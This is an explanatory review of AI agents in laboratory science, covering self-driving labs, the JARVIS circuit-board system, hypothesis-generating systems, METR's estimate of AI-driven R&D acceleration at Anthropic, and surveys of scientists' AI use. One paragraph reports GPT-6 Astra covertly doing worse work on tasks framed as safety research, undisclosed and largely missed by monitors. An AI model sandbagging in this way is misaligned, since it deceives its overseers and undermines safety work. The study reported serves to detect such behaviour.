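A language model that chooses experiments may rely more on what it has read than on incoming results. Gupta, Hartford and Liu, in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this with open-source models on problems in genetics and molecular chemistry. When they shuffled the experimental results, making the feedback meaningless, the models did just as well. Frontier models may use feedback better, and the Liverpool model clearly learned something from its batches. Still, the test explains why many laboratories prefer to combine a language model with a statistical method.

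Bayesian optimisation is the usual method for choosing the next experiment. A program fits a statistical model to the results so far, estimates how good each untried experiment would be and how uncertain that estimate is, and picks one that looks either promising or informative. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* tested combinations of a language model and a Bayesian optimiser on hydrogen production and on a simulated game of pétanque, and found that they beat the optimiser alone, especially early in the search.

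La Agente Óptima, from the University of Toronto and its partners, divides the work between an AI agent and an optimiser. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The agent turns it into an optimisation problem, writes the program that runs the experiments and steps in when something goes wrong, while the optimiser makes the routine choices. In a five-day campaign on a flow-chemistry machine in Amsterdam, the system raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. Möller and colleagues report that the campaign cost less and used much less starting material than one directed by people. A technician had to certify that the right vials were in place before the chemistry could begin.

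A second campaign missed its target but shows more about the agent's judgement. The agent had to find a liquid whose droplets meet a surface at an angle within one degree of 65°. Partway through, it noticed that the measurement had failed and corrected the problem. It reduced the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach 65°, and recommended changing the formulation. Möller and colleagues judged its conclusion correct. The agents in the shadow evaluations also gave up on their goals, but they reasoned badly from a few failed attempts.

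Analysing results may be easier to hand over to AI agents than choosing a research direction. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent propose a test of six oxidant systems for making a known orange dye, and chemists reviewed the plan. The agent then operated the measuring instrument. In one stretch of almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. It correctly ranked potassium permanganate first. Measuring only how much starting material had disappeared would not have been enough, because two of the other systems used up nearly all of it but made little dye. Three chemists reviewed and agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and a sample of the real compound later confirmed it.

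The researchers had asked the agent to measure every sample, so the real campaign didn't test whether it could choose samples well. In a replay with the stored data, it reached the best of the 28 samples at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. That reduction is useful, but the agent was choosing among a small set of mixtures for a reaction that chemists already understood.

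### Agents that set up the laboratory

Self-driving laboratories have usually needed engineers to program each new procedure. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, gave part of that job to GPT-6 Astra. The agent used photographs, equipment details and the machines' software interfaces to build a digital twin, a simulation of the laboratory. It worked out robot movements in the simulation, then refined them on the real equipment. For delicate steps, such as sliding a plate into an instrument made for human hands, it used cameras and force sensors to find a movement that worked, then saved that movement as a program.

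In the main demonstration, the agent made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light strikes them. It adapted the chemistry to the equipment and sent 236 commands to the liquid-handling robot, which filled a plate of 96 small wells with 48 combinations of acidity and ingredients. A robot arm then took the plate through 19 stages of sealing and loading. After eight hours, the brightest wells were among those at pH 10. This was the highest pH on the plate, so a chemist would naturally test higher values next, as they might have worked better. Bai and colleagues describe only one plate, so the experiment shows that the agent can carry out a screen but not that it can follow up on the result.

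People set the goal, approved the plan and prepared the starting solutions by hand in a fume hood. The method for making the quantum dots was already published. On a second machine, the agent learned to predict when liquid would reach each sensor, then ran ten reactions under expert supervision. Its predictions were off by less than 1.4 seconds for journeys of five to ten minutes. But it could not tell from the camera how deep a needle should go, so an operator had to help. The more ambitious demonstrations, including a robot that takes a lift to another floor, were done only in simulation.

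In the same project, a device for illuminating and stirring vials had no holder to keep them upright. The agent designed one with three openings, printed it in plastic, and had robot arms install it and put a vial in it. The holder worked. No identical part existed before, but any competent technician could have designed it in an afternoon.

An agent can acquire at least some practical knowledge that no paper contains and that resembles the tacit knowledge of human experimenters, as one pouring rule shows. In Xu, Jia and colleagues' *LabApprentice* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 taught itself to pour with a robot arm. It noticed that liquid kept arriving after it stopped pouring, so it saved a rule to stop 0.8 grams early, and later changed the margin to 1.2 grams. It reused such rules in a four-hour procedure for making an electrically conductive gel from a recipe that people had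 supplied. At one point it assumed that the arm was holding a lid, saw from the camera that the lid was on the bench, and picked it up again. Its two gels had conductivities of 0.71 and 1.12 siemens per metre, and a gel made by hand measured 0.71, but these are too few gels to compare their quality.

### Hypotheses that people tested

Other systems have contributed more of the ideas and less of the laboratory work. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of Gemini-based agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. It suggested existing drugs that might work against a type of leukaemia. Specialists chose which suggestions to test, and people at collaborating laboratories ran the tests, which confirmed some of the effects in cells. In the best-known example, Co-Scientist explained how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had already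 found that mechanism but not yet published it. The match was good evidence that the system can reach a specialist's conclusion, though the team already knew the answer to the question it asked.

FutureHouse's Robin carried out more of the research cycle itself. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear debris. It listed drugs to try, and people tested them on cells. Robin analysed the data, suggested a follow-up experiment and produced a second list of drugs. One drug on that list, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, had a strong effect in the cells. The idea and much of the reasoning came from Robin, although a result in cells is only an early step towards a treatment.

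Ferreira da Silva and colleagues discuss a third example, in which AI agents designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against variants of the coronavirus. People made the nanobodies, some of which bound to their targets. In all of these cases people chose the problem, decided which proposals to test, and ran the physical experiments. The human choice of proposals is a stronger objection to calling these systems autonomous than the human role in running experiments. Running an experiment can be routine work, and a scientist who sends samples to a contract laboratory is still doing the research.

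### JARVIS: from a sentence to a circuit board

The most complete case of an agent making a device is JARVIS, a system built at the University of Georgia. It uses Claude Opus 5.5 for reasoning and controls a robot arm, a desktop circuit-board printer, a machine that places electronic parts, and two measuring instruments. In November 2026, Zhou, Hong and colleagues reported in *JARVIS* that the system they built had designed, built and tested a notch filter, a circuit that removes one frequency from a signal and leaves the others alone. Engineers use such filters to remove the 60 Hz hum of the US electricity grid.

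A person asked an AI agent for a notch filter as working hardware. The agent specified that the filter should weaken a 60 Hz signal by at least 40 decibels, to a hundredth of its voltage or less, and leave distant frequencies nearly unchanged. It then wrote a program that would pass a board only if it met the 40-decibel requirement and three others: the notch lay within 1 Hz of 60 Hz, its edges were within 10% of their planned positions, and signals at 1 Hz and 10,000 Hz changed by no more than 0.6 decibels, or about 7%.

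The agent then chose a twin-T circuit, which engineers have known since the 1930s. The signal takes two paths, each shaped like a letter T, and at one frequency the two parts arrive with opposite signs and cancel. That frequency is

f = 1 / (2πRC),

where R is the main resistance and C the main capacitance. The agent picked resistors of 26,400 ohms and capacitors of 100 nanofarads, which gives 60.29 Hz. It simulated 300 boards with small random errors in the parts, and all of them weakened the hum by more than 43 decibels. It then drew the board and wrote the programs for each machine.

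Before using any material, the agent rehearsed the whole job in a digital twin of the bench and found five mistakes. The worst was in its test plan, which had no measurements between 56.2 and 68.1 Hz. The test would have missed the deepest part of the notch and rejected a good board. In addition, the pattern that the printer draws to get its ink flowing would have crossed the circuit, so the agent changed the layout to move the pattern.

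After the person read the plan and typed one sentence of approval, the agent worked through 42 steps in 2 hours and 39 minutes without help. The robot arm scanned the bench, put a blank board on the printer and fitted the printer's tools. The printer drew the wiring in silver ink, baked it and added solder paste. The other machine then placed the 14 parts, and a second heating melted the solder. When the printer failed to recognise a tool, the agent had the arm remove it and fit it again. When part of the printer's software froze, the agent checked the circuit's position, found it within 0.2 mm of the correct place and carried on. Heating and cooling alone took 93 minutes, so the run would have been only 1.7 times as fast even if everything else had been instant.

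Finally, the arm pressed a test head onto the board. A real-time simulator, which produces test signals and records the response, measured the board at 96 frequencies. An oscilloscope was supposed to check all of these readings, but because of a flaw in the agent's test program it captured only six, which agreed closely with the simulator's. The notch lay at 60.29 Hz, exactly as predicted, and the board weakened the hum by 50.6 decibels, to about 1/340 of its original voltage. But the board failed one check, so it did not pass by the agent's own rule. At 1 Hz it reduced the signal by 1.29 decibels (about 14%), more than twice the decibel limit.

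### What went wrong with the filter

The agent investigated the failure sensibly. Wrong part values would have moved the notch, and a bad solder joint would have made it shallower, but the notch had done neither. The agent concluded that the measuring equipment was drawing more current from the filter than expected, as if through a resistance of 340,000 ohms instead of the 909,000 it had assumed. It proposed dividing every resistance by ten and multiplying every capacitance by ten, which would leave the notch where it is but make the filter less sensitive to whatever it is connected to. The simulation predicts that the new board would pass. The agent had drawn and rehearsed the board but hadn't built it when the paper appeared.

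An experienced engineer might have avoided the problem. The agent had forecast a loss of 0.47 decibels at 1 Hz for the first board, which left little room under the limit of 0.6. The simulator's documentation also lists a resistance of 500,000 ohms to ground that the agent had left out. In parallel with the 1,000,000 ohms the agent did include, this gives about 333,000 ohms, very close to the value it inferred from the failure. The agent had probably overlooked a line in the manual, though Zhou and colleagues say that leakage across the board is also possible. The new design also has a thin margin, because at full voltage and high frequency it would draw 15 milliamperes, exactly the rating of the simulator's outputs.

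Zhou and colleagues compare the board to the work of "a capable newcomer rather than a seasoned designer", which seems fair. They also point out that a first run on real machines rarely goes this smoothly, even for an experienced engineer. The agent failed its own test, but to its credit, it had set the limits before the measurement and reported the failure instead of loosening them.

### Autonomous engineering without invention

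JARVIS made most of the decisions that an engineer would make, including how deep the notch should be, which circuit to use, how to lay out the board and how to test it. Before the timed run, people assembled the bench, and the agent first ran its new movements slowly with a person at the emergency stop. The 2 hours and 39 minutes don't include the design, the rehearsals or this preparation. A person also stood by the emergency stop during the run but never had to use it. The requirement for approval was a safety measure and hardly counts as direction, since the person changed nothing in the plan.

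The result is therefore good evidence of autonomous engineering, at least on a small scale. It isn't evidence of invention, because the person had already named the kind of device, the circuit is in textbooks, and anyone can buy a better notch filter. Only the particular board and the system that made it were new. The case for invention would be stronger if the person had asked only for a cleaner signal and the agent had come up with an unfamiliar circuit.

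Choosing a filter also made the work easier to judge. Engineers can calculate how an ideal twin-T behaves and measure a real one to within a fraction of a decibel in minutes. Testing a new battery would take months of charging and discharging, and its failures could have many causes. The paper reports only one run of one design. One success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed, particularly since the same model passed only about a quarter of its attempts at physics projects in FrontierPhysics.

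### Conception in patent law

Patent law applies a stricter test of who invented something. In the United States, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, which means forming an idea so complete that a skilled person could put it into practice without much further research. Building and testing it do not count. In guidance issued in November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and asks whether a human conceived the invention. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had earlier challenged the assumption that inventors are human by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a food container and an emergency light. A US federal appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 ruled that an inventor must be a human being. The courts were interpreting patent statutes and did not decide whether DABUS had come up with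 the ideas, so their rulings are not evidence about what AI can do.

Conception is still a useful test because it separates having an idea from building and testing it. In a 1994 US case about the HIV drug AZT, the court found that a company's scientists had conceived of using AZT against HIV before government scientists tested it, so the government scientists were not inventors on most of the patents. By the same reasoning, the people who tested ripasudil for Robin would not be inventors merely because they did the experiments, and Robin would have a better claim if the law allowed one. JARVIS did nearly all the building and testing, but that work does not count as invention in patent law, and the circuit it used had been conceived ninety years earlier. A-Lab's targets came from a database of predictions, so its robots would have been carrying out somebody else's idea even if every compound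 had been new.

### Who made the decisions in the laboratory

The table sets out the five research decisions for the main cases.

| System | Problem | Idea | Design of the test | Carrying out | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | People | Known reactions | GPT-4 | Robot, with people moving plates | People |
| A-Lab | People | Predicted compounds from databases | Software | Robots | Software, which critics found unreliable |
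| Liverpool catalysis study | People | Language model, from 25 given ingredients | Language model | Robots, with people restarting failed batches | Language model, with people finding its errors |
| La Agente Óptima | People | Optimiser, within set limits | Agent and optimiser | Robots, with a technician checking vials | Agent |
| Self-Building Labs | People | Known chemistry | Agent, with people approving | Robots, with people preparing solutions | Agent and people |
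| Co-Scientist | People | System | People, using its proposals | People | People |
| Robin | People | System | System and people | People | System and people |
| JARVIS | A person | Agent, using a standard circuit | Agent | Robots | Agent's test program |

In none of these cases did an AI system conceive, design and test a new technology without substantial human direction. JARVIS comes closest on design and testing, and Robin on conception. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues found no verified instance of an agent making a new discovery and confirming it in its own experiments. La Agente Óptima, Self-Building Labs and JARVIS, which appeared later, extend what agents can do with equipment but report no new discoveries.

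The gap between proposing hypotheses and running experiments may be smaller than it looks. The model that ran JARVIS can also propose hypotheses, and a laboratory could in principle connect a system like Robin to robots that can handle cells. That would remove the specialist who currently picks the sensible proposals and notices when a detector is saturated, and the Liverpool study suggests that both jobs still matter.

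Companies may also have results they haven't published. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that Lila Sciences has raised roughly $500 million for robotic laboratories and Periodic Labs raised $300 million to search for new materials. Both had released little peer-reviewed evidence by the summer of 2026, so it is too early to say whether their laboratories have done better than those with published results.

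## Measurements and surveys of AI use in working research

AI companies get the newest models first and have plenty of computing power, so autonomous research should show up there early. The closest outside study of one such company, Anthropic, estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been up to October 2025, mostly because of AI. People still directed the most important work. Scientists elsewhere also report that AI saves them a lot of time, but they estimated the savings themselves and use AI mostly for reading and writing.

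### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used to train models, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

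In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were around 1.3 times or 3 times.

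The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the scale is arbitrary, and five points near the top represent as much progress as five points lower down only under certain assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that other assumptions give anything from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well.

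The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could show a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in that rate more likely.

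### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is running at 2.0 times the old rate and 80% of the increase comes from AI, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. If progress is instead running at 1.4 times the old rate, the rate without AI would be about 1.1 times, and AI would be adding about a third of the old rate. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

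Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

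A large personal speed-up is at least compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. A model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is

A × C,

where C is training compute and A measures how efficiently the algorithms use it. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Suppose algorithms and compute each contributed half of the old growth. To double the total while compute grows as before, the contribution from algorithms has to rise from 0.5 to 1.5, so algorithms must improve three times as fast. If they had contributed two thirds of the old growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

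Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. In a simple model where their labour L and the compute for experiments K matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(L × K).

With K unchanged, discovering improvements three times as fast requires nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for algorithms improving two to three times as fast, which would require four to nine times as much labour. She raises the labour estimate to perhaps ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

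Her figure is close to the employees' 12, but the agreement depends on the assumption that labour and compute have equal weights. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, tripling the rate of discovery would take less than five times as much labour. The calculation still illustrates the bottleneck argument well, since researchers could work ten times as fast while the company's models improved only twice as fast.

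### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers accelerate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

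Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR depends on AI companies for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access in future. But according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the conclusion does not seem to just confirm what they already believed.

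### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

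METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

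An expectation is enough under the policy, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement, and METR's estimate is better evidence of what had already happened. Neither measures autonomy directly, because a company could double its rate of progress while people chose every experiment, if AI did enough of the other work.

### Faster research and autonomous research

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

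One researcher reports that coding a single idea could take a day or two before AI, so researchers skipped some experiments. With AI, they try far more ideas. In this case, the model does much of the work of testing ideas, while the researchers still come up with them and interpret the results.

METR's public report gives no figures for the separate stages of model training. Epoch AI divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. Two companies might both progress twice as fast as before, one by letting AI write all its code while people choose the experiments, and the other by letting agents run small projects from start to finish. On a task list, the first would have high ratings for programming and low ones for choosing experiments, while the second would have middling ratings throughout.

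Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work suggest that current models are closer to the first pattern, since they were better at coding and data analysis than at turning a promising direction into an experiment. The agents in the shadow evaluations also handled the engineering well and failed mainly on research judgement. The stages most likely to remain human are therefore choosing what to study, deciding which experiment would settle the question and judging whether the result is worth building on.

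A poor result on a research task can also understate a model's ability, because the model may do worse work than it is capable of without the user noticing. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop in quality. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI associated the drop with GPT-6 Astra's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause.

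### How scientists use ChatGPT

Outside the AI companies, the most detailed evidence comes from *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analysed more than 580,000 research messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined OpenAI's free-access programme for researchers. Of those scientists, 251 also answered a survey. To protect privacy, software sorted the messages by purpose without anyone reading them, so nobody could check the sorting by hand.

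智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication another 27%. The study also found that 68% of the scientists had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, but it counted anyone who sent at least three such messages during the study period.

In about 35% of the messages about ideas, the scientist supplied a specific question and asked ChatGPT for help with it. In 36%, the scientist asked it to improve an existing idea, and in 23%, to propose research questions. The other 6% did not fit these categories. Scientists therefore supplied the starting point about three times as often as they asked for one. Even when ChatGPT proposed the questions, a scientist had to choose among them. Liao has said that nobody yet knows how many of ChatGPT's ideas end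 up in finished papers.

Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request required more expertise. This suggests that they supervise difficult work more closely. Follow-up messages are only a rough measure of supervision, though, because a scientist who checks a derivation on paper or discards a bad answer may not send one.

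According to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, surveyed scientists estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality. They thought that without AI, coding would take nearly three times as long and developing ideas twice as long. About 45% said that the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited AI's value. More than a quarter of the scientists in the study had used AI to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or ban this in peer review.

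The headline figure is a forecast, with 98% expecting AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), respondents had to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and say how much sooner it would come with AI. About half answered three to six years.

OpenAI has an interest in these results. Two of the study's three researchers work there and the third is a contractor, and the company published the study the same day it announced it would expand the free programme to 200,000 researchers. The participants had also chosen to join, so they probably like AI more than most scientists do. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the reported gains because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity.

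Google's figures imply a much smaller gain. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, saving seven hours means the same work would have taken 47 hours without AI, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. A speed-up of 1.9 times would mean saving 36 hours. Google's sample includes less frequent users, with only about half using AI daily, and OpenAI's respondents may have been thinking mainly of tasks where AI helps. Google also sells AI, so commercial interest does not explain the difference.

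The scientists in Google's survey also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output. One would expect both if AI speeds up idea generation and analysis but not testing.

### Publication records

Publication records don't rely on self-assessment. Hao and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who use AI publish more than those who don't. However, AI use was associated with a 4.6% reduction in the range of topics studied. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, raised a similar concern about OpenAI's results, namely that scientists who get their ideas from AI may converge on the same popular topics.

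These comparisons do not show that AI caused either effect. A large, well-funded group is likely to publish more papers and to adopt new tools early, so its members would probably have published more even without AI. AI works best where data are plentiful. It may draw scientists towards those subjects, or they may have been moving there already and adopted AI because it suited the data.

The records are even less informative about autonomy. A biologist who trained a neural network to count cells qualifies as a user of AI, although she chose the question, designed the experiment and interpreted the result herself. Many of the papers also predate AI agents that could have done more than tasks like counting cells.

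OpenAI planned to give places in the November round of its free-access programme to the first 50,000 eligible applicants and two collaborators each, which favours scientists who were already keenest to use AI. A lottery could have provided better evidence of how access affects research. Researchers could later have compared the publications of applicants who got a place with those of applicants who did not, and any systematic difference would have been due to access.
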